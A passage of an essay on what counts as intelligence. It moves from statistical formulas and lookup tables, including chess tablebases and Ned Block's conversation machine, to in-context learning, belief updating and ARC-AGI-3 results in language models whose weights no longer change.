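Some experts probably pass this test. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from an algorithm's data, there is reason to think that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can fully replace them. But according to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), formulas have outperformed clinicians even in studies where the clinicians had additional facts. This suggests that experts often see a reason to override the formula where there is none, or give too much weight to facts that matter only a little.

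Dawes suggests that experts might not notice when a formula outperforms them because people easily remember the cases a formula got wrong and rarely record their own mistakes. A hospital in Ann Arbor, for example, stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of nobody who had found a more accurate clinician.

There is only indirect evidence on how often overruling a formula helps, because the court studies compare whole sets of decisions rather than individual overrides. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the judges' departures from the algorithm seem to have done harm overall. Where judges deciding alone did better than the PSA, following all its recommendations would have made things worse. The benefit of overruling probably depends on how good the formula is and on what the judges know that it leaves out.

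Recht makes a different objection, that the contest favours formulas from the start. If only average accuracy counts, and everyone with the same data must get the same prediction, then the best prediction for each group is the rate at which the outcome occurs in that group. That rate was 30% in the parole example, and statistical formulas estimate such rates from past cases. A doctor or judge may reasonably care about things that an average leaves out, such as how a decision affects a particular person. This limits what the formulas' success proves, since a better prediction does not always lead to a better decision. But Recht's objection can't fully explain the formulas' success, because a formula with random weights does not estimate those rates well and still did at least as well as the judges in Dawes's five tasks.

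A fixed formula also depends on the future being like the past. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within a few years. Technology companies avoid this by constantly retraining their prediction systems. So a fixed rule does best when the domain is stable, people already know which facts matter and in which direction, and the data is too sparse or noisy to learn anything more precise. With plenty of good data, a method that learns its weights should do better, as regression did with the 861 patients.

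Burgess's score met these conditions well enough to match two psychiatrists, but it could only predict parole outcomes. In the achievement sense, that is very little intelligence, and some of the credit belongs to Burgess, who chose the 21 facts.

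## Lookup tables: perfect chess endgames and an imagined perfect conversation

Using a lookup table takes even less computation than Burgess's parole score, which required some addition. The table lists every situation that can arise, with a response next to each, so the user only has to find the right row. A rule can hardly be more fixed than this, yet in some games it gives perfect play.

People make such tables by working backwards from the end of the game. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses against good play. With four or five left, the player can win by leaving three. Each answer follows from the answers for smaller piles.

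Chess programmers do the same for the end of a game. They choose a set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook, and list every legal arrangement with White to move and with Black to move. A program marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats this step, recording how many moves each win takes, until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws. A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so the programmers have to build the tables for fewer pieces first.

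The tables grow quickly as pieces are added. The seven-piece tables, counting both kings, cover about 424 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. Lichess, a free chess website, reports in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* that Bojun Guo needed five months to generate them on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of working memory. Lichess' *Op1* announces a table for many of the eight-piece positions that occur in practice, which takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes). A complete eight-piece table might need around 10,000 terabytes.

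Some wins in these tables are far longer than a person could work out. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that seven-piece tables revealed a forced mate in 549 moves in 2012. Marc Bourzutschky later found an eight-piece position without pawns in which White needs 584 moves just to give mate or reach a won position with fewer pieces.

The tables have also corrected human experts. From 1851, chess books taught that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops if it reached a certain defensive position. In 1983, a table built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops win from almost any starting position, although winning can take 66 moves. In the late 1970s, Thompson had used another table to defend with a rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a queen and had bet that he could win. Browne could have won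 in 31 moves but had not done so after 50. He studied the ending and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) report solving a whole game. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to list, so they built tables for the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play they needed reached the tables. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers turned out to be a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a program that follows the solution never loses.

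Programs that only estimate who is ahead can have blind spots, and a simple plan has beaten a superhuman Go program. A complete table has no blind spots, so experience can't improve it as long as the rules stay the same. But suppose the players of the counter game agree that whoever takes the last counter now loses. The table below gives the right move for each pile under both rules. "Lost" means that no move wins against good play.

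| Counters left | Last counter wins | Last counter loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | lost |
| 2 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 3 | lost | take 2 |
| 4 | take 1 | lost |
| 5 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 6 | lost | take 2 |

The old table is now misleading. With two or five counters left, it gives the one move that turns a win into a loss, and with three or six it lists a winnable position as lost. Tables for real chess can have a similar fault. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a table built without that rule lists some positions as wins even though the defender can claim a draw in time.

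A person who understood the counter game would soon adapt. The program that built the old table could build a new one after someone changed a line or two of its code. The table can neither adapt nor build a new table, so it has very little intelligence in the achievement sense. But it is narrow only because it lists the positions of a single game, and a larger table could list more.

### A table for conversation

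In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that covers everything a person could type in an hour. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to behave in the right way, which many people took from the Turing Test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

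Block began by making this view as strong as he could. The original test is weak partly because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore left out the judge and defined intelligence in conversation as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He chose the word "capacity" so that a thinker who is paralysed, or who prefers to seem stupid, would still count as intelligent. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define what makes a reply sensible.

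The number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. To build Block's machine, an enormous team of programmers goes through all these conversations and records every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and types out the fourth line. In a version that stores fewer conversations, the programmers record only one reply to each remark, and the conversations form a branching tree.

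Block's argument then has four steps:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has this capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity. It would also have replied sensibly to anything else the judge might have typed.
3. The machine is not intelligent. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So intelligence is more than a capacity to behave in certain ways, and it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

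Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It rules out one way of producing behaviour but leaves open which ways count as intelligent, so Martians who processed information very differently from humans could still be intelligent.

The argument applies to sight and movement as well as typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that pass on pictures made of black and white dots, as in a newspaper. Only a finite number of sequences of these pictures could reach it in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and build a robot that responds to each with a suitable movement.

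Pruss (2024) makes a similar argument about a typical person called Alice. If, for every finite sequence of questions and answers, there is an answer Alice would give next, then a machine that stored all those answers would win Turing's game as often as she does. Pruss concludes that we don't need an experiment to know that some machine could pass.

### Whose intelligence the machine displays

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He answers the objection that this would be true of any machine people program by saying that it depends on what the programmers put in. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. But if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though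 their parents did a lot to produce it.

He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing Black against one and White against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He looks like a genius until people learn that he is copying.

The programmers' role can't be the whole explanation, however. In a footnote, Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had arisen by cosmic accident. His real reason for calling it unintelligent is that its processing is so elementary. It only matches one string of text against others and reads out the next line. Block admits he can't say much about what richer processing would involve, though he suggests it might include applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

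He thinks the argument works anyway, because people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if they had no better definition. That is fair, but people disagree about whether the machine is intelligent, while everyone agrees that paper clips are not alive.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the machine might be intelligent. He thinks people should consider the table as a whole instead of imagining a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had compared the machine to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott says this comparison commits the common fallacy of treating one part of a computer as a person and judging the computer by what that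 person would understand.

McDermott also asks where the table came from. Suppose a team of actors works out Aunt Bertha's replies, preparing an answer to each possible next remark while the judge is still typing. The judge is then really talking to the actors. McDermott sees no reason this should change if they work two or three remarks ahead, or prepare the whole conversation in advance. He therefore rules out tables made by actors, since such a table only passes on the actors' intelligence.

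Instead, McDermott supposes that researchers have written an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. He leaves aside whether it has conscious experiences. In an hour, such a program can go through only a finite number of states. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, could therefore gradually replace the model's reasoning with a vast set of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this, reply with that", without changing any of its replies, until it became Block's table. McDermott finds no point in this process at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table.

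A smaller case suggests why this may not follow. One program multiplies three-digit numbers by long multiplication, and another stores all 810,000 products. A compiler could turn the first program into the second one product at a time without changing any answers. But the finished program no longer multiplies anything, because the compiler did the multiplying when it filled in the table. Filling in Aunt Bertha's replies would likewise mean working out what she would say in every possible conversation, so the reasoning may have finished before the judge typed anything. This objection doesn't depend on imagining a clerk. The gradual change also doesn't show that the reasoning survives, since a heap of sand disappears gradually too if someone removes one grain at a time.

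McDermott's argument makes it harder to dismiss the table as a trick, because the table might contain the results of a lot of real reasoning. In that respect, the table resembles the fruit fly's inborn preference, which natural selection had adjusted before the fly hatched.

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If he is right, Block's example supports, rather than undermines, a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of behaviour.

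This reply works only if the machine behaves differently from a thinker, but Block designed it to reply sensibly throughout the hour. A difference is easier to find after the hour, when the machine has no replies left. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and that people have limits too. Few people could pass a ninety-year test, and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one.

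A judge could also restart the version with one reply per remark, type the same things again and get the same conversation. But McDermott points out that any physical system would also repeat itself if someone could return it to exactly the same state. So Ben-Yami's reply is hard to defend for an hour-long test, though it is stronger if the conversation has no time limit.

### Why no one could build it

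Block's machine would be absurdly large. He cites an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

McDermott limits the judge mostly to common words and still counts more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. With fifty exchanges, the number of branches in the tree of possible conversations has more than 17,000 digits.

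Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if it used all the storage that physics allows. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which is a cautious estimate. That makes about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so each extra second multiplies it by about 100,000. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, the longest test it can pass is

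seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

Shieber then supposes that the whole universe is a storage device, with a bit in every Planck volume, a region vastly smaller than an atom. That gives about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation (610 divided by 16.7). A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add only 0.6 seconds.

Even this limit is too high, because the machine has to fetch its replies. Light takes billions of years to arrive from most of the universe, so the machine could use only the storage that a signal can reach during the test. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could handle a test of 5.6 seconds. In his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

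Block had already answered that the size doesn't matter, because he was criticising a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He adds that matter may be infinitely divisible in some regions of the universe, where the recordings could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber's calculation doesn't refute this argument about the definition, but it shows that the argument has little bearing on actual tests. A machine in this universe that talked sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chose could not be using a complete table.

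Block also suggests that a more modest machine could combine a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's, since people in a long test would get bored, misread things and ramble. McDermott doubts that tricks would save much. For example, the judge might say that his name is Pradeep and ask for it later, so a complete table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A programmer can avoid this by storing the name and inserting it in later replies, but then the machine is no longer a pure table, because it records something during the conversation. McDermott thinks anyone who shrank the table enough to make it practical would have to solve many of the hard problems of AI.

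### Learning that is written out in advance

The chess table needs only the current position, because it doesn't matter how the players got there. In Block's table, each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. If the judge gives his name as Pradeep, the machine follows a branch on which the right answer to "What's my name?" is "Pradeep". If he says Fred, it follows another branch. The judge could also teach the machine the counter game and then change the rule about the last counter. The machine's next move would fit the new rule, because the programmers had prepared for that conversation too. It would seem to have learned, although the table had not changed.

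A table could copy the guesses of the player who counted heads in the coin game, and anyone who saw only the guesses couldn't tell the table from the player. But the table would need a row for every sequence of results she might have seen. Each round has three possible results (no heads, one or two), so the table needs one row for the first round, three for the second, nine for the third, and so on, or 29,524 rows for ten rounds.

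For 100 rounds, the table needs about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ rows, while the player still only has to remember how many heads she has seen and how many rounds have passed. She can also guess in round 101, for which the table has no row.

A programmer could make the table much smaller by merging all the rows that have the same round and the same number of heads, because the player makes the same guess in each of them. This leaves 10,000 rows for 100 rounds. But to use the smaller table, the player has to keep count of the heads, and that count is all the player needs to estimate how biased the coins are. So making the table practical brings back something very like a belief that changes with the evidence.

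Theorem 11 in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) implies that for any agent, some lookup table gets almost the same score on a version of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments. Some environments count for more than others, and later rewards count for less.

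The proof is short. Store what the agent would do in its first k steps, whatever it might have observed, and choose any single action to repeat for ever after. The table and the agent earn the same expected reward for the first k steps. After that, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the two scores can differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls on later steps:

difference in score ≤ weight of all steps after k / weight of all steps

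For example, if each step counts 1% less than the one before, this share is 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 at 459 steps. A table covering 459 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of the agent it copies, even if the agent would have kept learning forever.

The theorem applies even to AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser that no computer can run. It proves only that a suitable table exists, not that anyone could work out what to put in it. The table would also be enormous. If the agent could receive ten different inputs at each step, 459 steps would need about 10⁴⁵⁸ rows.

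So in the achievement sense, a large enough table is almost exactly as intelligent as the agent it copies, however simple its workings. Anyone who agrees with Block about the machine has a reason to think that intelligence involves more than achievement. Those who accept the achievement sense can reply that the table does succeed, and that people find it unintelligent only because they are used to much smaller tables.

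Watching a system's behaviour for a limited time therefore can't show whether it is updating its beliefs or following a table. If intelligence requires updating, the requirement must concern how the system works inside, how efficiently it works, or how it copes with situations nobody listed in advance.

Block's own view is that intelligence depends on how a system works inside. On such a view, one could require the system to hold some kind of belief and revise it, as the player does with her count. But no test of what a system says or does could show by itself whether it is intelligent, so someone would have to examine how it works.

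Efficiency is closer to how AI researchers have thought about intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, thought the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. The player who counts heads meets this condition, but the full table does not. Wang's definition excludes Block's machine for a related reason, since the machine never has to manage with insufficient knowledge or resources.

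Block replied that Dennett had already conceded his point by setting a condition on what goes on inside a system. He also thought the condition was either too strict or too lenient. If a system must avoid the explosion entirely, people might fail, since human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a compact version of Block's machine might pass. Shieber's figures make the second worry less serious, because a pure table small enough to fit in the universe could cover only a few seconds of conversation.

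Efficiency may still not be sufficient for intelligence. Block describes a computer that works out what a person will say by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it might run for years without a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either, though he admits he has only sketched the argument.

The remaining possibility is that updating matters because situations keep arising that nobody prepared for. Block considers the objection that a machine whose replies were recorded last year couldn't discuss this year's events in the Middle East. He answers that someone can be intelligent without following the news, like a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

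This is a good answer for a single hour, but Crusoe could read the newspapers after his rescue and remember them a week later. The machine can respond sensibly to news that the judge types in, as long as the programmers included that conversation. When the next test begins, it starts again from the top of the same tree, and its replies won't reflect the news unless the judge repeats it or the programmers make new recordings.

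## Language models whose weights no longer change

Like Block's machine, a language model starts every new conversation in the same state. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. The model calculates each prediction from the text so far, using numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so conversations don't change them.

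A language model whose weights no longer change is a fixed rule in the sense that the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next word. Replies can still differ, because the program usually picks among the likely words at random. The probabilities depend on everything in the context, the text the model can read at that moment, which includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any added notes. A user who gives his name as Pradeep can therefore ask for it an hour later and get the right answer.

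Block's machine did this with a separate branch for every name. Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller language models, has about 12 billion weights. That is far too few to store that many branches, so it has to compute replies to conversations that nobody listed in advance.

### Learning from the text so far

A user can invent a code, give three examples of it, and ask the model to encode a fourth word. If the examples help, the model has learned something without its weights changing. Researchers call this in-context learning.

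One explanation is that training a model to predict text produces something close to Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in. Suppose the training text consists of 2,000 records of coin tosses. Half come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the records don't mention which coin it was. About 125 of the fair records begin with three heads, and so do about 512 of the biased ones. The fourth toss is also heads in about 62 of those fair records and 410 of those biased ones. A model that predicts these records as well as possible will therefore give a fourth head, after three heads, a probability of

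(62 + 410) / (125 + 512) ≈ 0.74

The model would have given heads a 65% chance on the first toss. After three heads it gives 74%, combining the prior stored in its weights with the evidence in the text. Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The biased coin lands heads 80% of the time and the fair coin 50%. Three heads raise the probability that the coin is biased from 50% to about 80%, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

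This argument is about a perfect predictor, which real models match only some of the time. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, describe mixed results from earlier research. Gupta and colleagues found that models could follow Bayes' rule on coin tosses if they saw enough tosses, even when they started with a biased prior. But Falck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and other researchers found that the order of the examples affects a model's answers. Order should not matter in the coin example, because two heads and a tail are equally strong evidence in any order.

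In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested language models on a more realistic task, in which the model recommends flights to a user and has to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (He et al., 2026), which reuses the task, describes an ideal assistant that holds a probability for each possible set of preferences, updates it after every choice, and uses the result as its prior in the next round. For example, if a user takes a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, the assistant should become more confident that price matters to this user. The paper reports that the language models did not update this way, and that Qiu's team proposed training them to imitate the ideal assistant's predictions.

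Such training changes the weights so that the model will learn better after they are frozen again. It closely parallels the selection that made Mery's fruit flies better at learning.

Newer models do better when they can work through the calculation. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated in context, but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code. They could then closely approximate even answers that no exact formula gives. Long reasoning and code help when someone has posed a problem as a probability question, but they may help less in a conversation where nobody has noticed that there is anything to calculate.

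### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how far advice changes a model's mind. The researchers asked a model which of two figures was a city's latitude, and took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked again, adding advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. In half the conditions the model could see its original answer. In the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx", which wouldn't work with people because they would remember what they had said.

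Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were random variation, because the model had no record of its first answer. But the confidence figures are also evidence of the same bias. When the model got no advice, its confidence was on average 21 points too high if it could see its earlier answer, even though that answer gave it no new information. If the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

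In an easier test, about which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

Opposing advice, however, had too much effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its first answer should fall to

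(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

In this example, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should keep it after opposing advice, but be less sure of it. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. A fall that large would take the model in the example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount.

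The clearest mistake involved advisers with 50% accuracy, who are no better than a coin toss on a two-option question and should have no influence. But when its own answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's option unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

A larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. The first two also gave too much weight to opposing advice, but o1-preview did not provide the probabilities needed to check for this. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

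He and colleagues used a test that needs neither an adviser nor a correct answer. It relies on the fact that someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her belief to move in a particular direction on average. Take the heating engineer when she is 75% confident that the valve is faulty. There is a 62.5% chance that her next test will point to a fault, which would take her to 90%, and a 37.5% chance that it will point to a sound valve, which would take her back to 50%. On average she ends up at

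0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is where she started. If she expected to end up higher, she ought to be more confident already. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

The researchers had six models reason about three kinds of question: forecasts, opinions from a Reddit forum whose users invite counterarguments, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o rated how confident the reasoning sounded at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line:

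change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error

If the models followed Bayes' rule, the slope β₁ should be about zero. A slope of 0.1 means a belief that starts ten points higher rises, on average, one point more at each step of the reasoning.

When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and topic, so the reasoning tended to push a model further towards whatever it favoured at the start. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference. Debate seems to have helped with forecasts. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was clearly different from zero.

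A positive slope can result from good reasoning. If a model's first answers are too cautious, such as 60% for things that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should make them more extreme. But larger slopes should then go with better forecasts, and in this study they went with worse ones.

The study covered only the models' own reasoning, without new evidence from outside, which may explain why its results differ so much from Gemma's reaction to advice. A model can revise its first view too little when it reasons alone and too readily when someone disagrees, but its stated beliefs change in both cases.

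### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a more direct measure of how well a system adapts than stated confidence is. It counts the actions a system needs to learn and beat an unfamiliar game. Chollet created the ARC-AGI series, and the scoring follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

The games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 squares and come without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player uses some actions to explore and others to carry out a plan, so the total number of actions reflects both learning and play.

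The score for each level depends on how the system's number of actions compares with a person's:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a system that learns that level as quickly as a person and then gets stuck scores less than 7%.

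People given no instructions solved all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model at launch was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. ARC Prize later put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

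The two versions use different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning setting at "none", and 62.7% with the standard harness at the maximum setting.

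Both harnesses run the same model, so the difference comes from what the model can carry forward from earlier moves. Much of what Astra learns about a game is apparently in that record. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. These notes serve the same purpose as the coin player's count of heads, and they change with the evidence while the weights stay the same.

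People disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. One reason to leave the model to manage its own notes is that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory among the abilities that the new benchmark was meant to require. A reason to preserve the model's reasoning for it is that a person who plays the game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar complaint about how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was scored. The model's official score was 7.8%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 38.3% once OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed old context. That is a nearly fivefold gain, but OpenAI describes it as a tripling, so the two figures probably don't cover exactly the same games.

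Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness built with knowledge of the benchmark is not. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence in the first result seems to have come from the designers, just as Block attributed his machine's intelligence to its programmers.

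The harness also matters when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Scores have risen further since then. The newest results for the standard harness come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

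| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

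The 97.7% for Fable is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's higher score. Many other models in that list still score close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which uses static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games.

The best models now learn these games with fewer actions than most people. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

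However, some of the rise since March may not be due to better learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as similar as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. Its very low score on the original benchmark may therefore partly reflect trouble with images and spatial reasoning rather than an inability to work out rules.

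Newer models may also have had practice with similar puzzles. As The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on such puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If practice explains part of the rise, part of what looks like quick learning is prior knowledge, and Chollet's definition was meant to separate the two.

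A model that had practised on similar games would still not know the rules of a new one. Astra's official score comes from games that are not public, so Astra probably had to discover at least their particular rules and goals as it played. On this evidence, a system with frozen weights can be intelligent in the learning sense, at least for the length of a game.

### Whether learning has to last beyond the session

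After the game, a model keeps nothing it has learned unless someone saves the record. Sutton and David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, consider this kind of limit serious. In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue for moving beyond systems that learn only from human data. In a talk about the paper, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, Sutton (2025) described the alternative as systems that learn from their own interactions and observations. Amii's argument for updating during use supports the same conclusion.

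Some experimental evidence suggests that changing the weights during use helps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, reports that systems that train on an individual puzzle while solving it can outperform models trained entirely beforehand. But this learning covers a single puzzle rather than months of work. The best models have also overtaken the early competition winners. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025, under tight limits on computing, while ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

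The alternative is to keep the weights fixed during use and rely on a long context, saved notes and regular retraining. Astra's results are strong evidence that a long context and saved notes can do a lot, and so is the paper that won the 2026 ARC Prize for papers. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. If someone saves such a history, a model can use on Friday what it found out on Monday. The model and its notes then form a system that revises its beliefs from day to day, even though the weights don't change.

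Retraining can add information missing from the notes. Developers release new models every few months, and each one can learn from material its predecessor never had. This works well if the world changes slowly compared with the time between models, for much the same reason that an inborn preference can serve a fruit fly well. Freezing the weights between releases also has advantages, because neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, and a developer who has tested a model for safety would have to keep testing it if it changed every day.

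The disagreement depends largely on how much of what a worker learns can be written down. A heating engineer can leave a note that a certain boiler gives false alarms, and a model could use that note as easily as a colleague could. After twenty years, she may also recognise a failing pump by its sound without being able to explain how. If most of what workers learn from long experience is like this, notes will miss much of it. Retraining could recover some of it, but only months later, and only if someone had recorded the sounds and what turned out to be wrong with the pumps.

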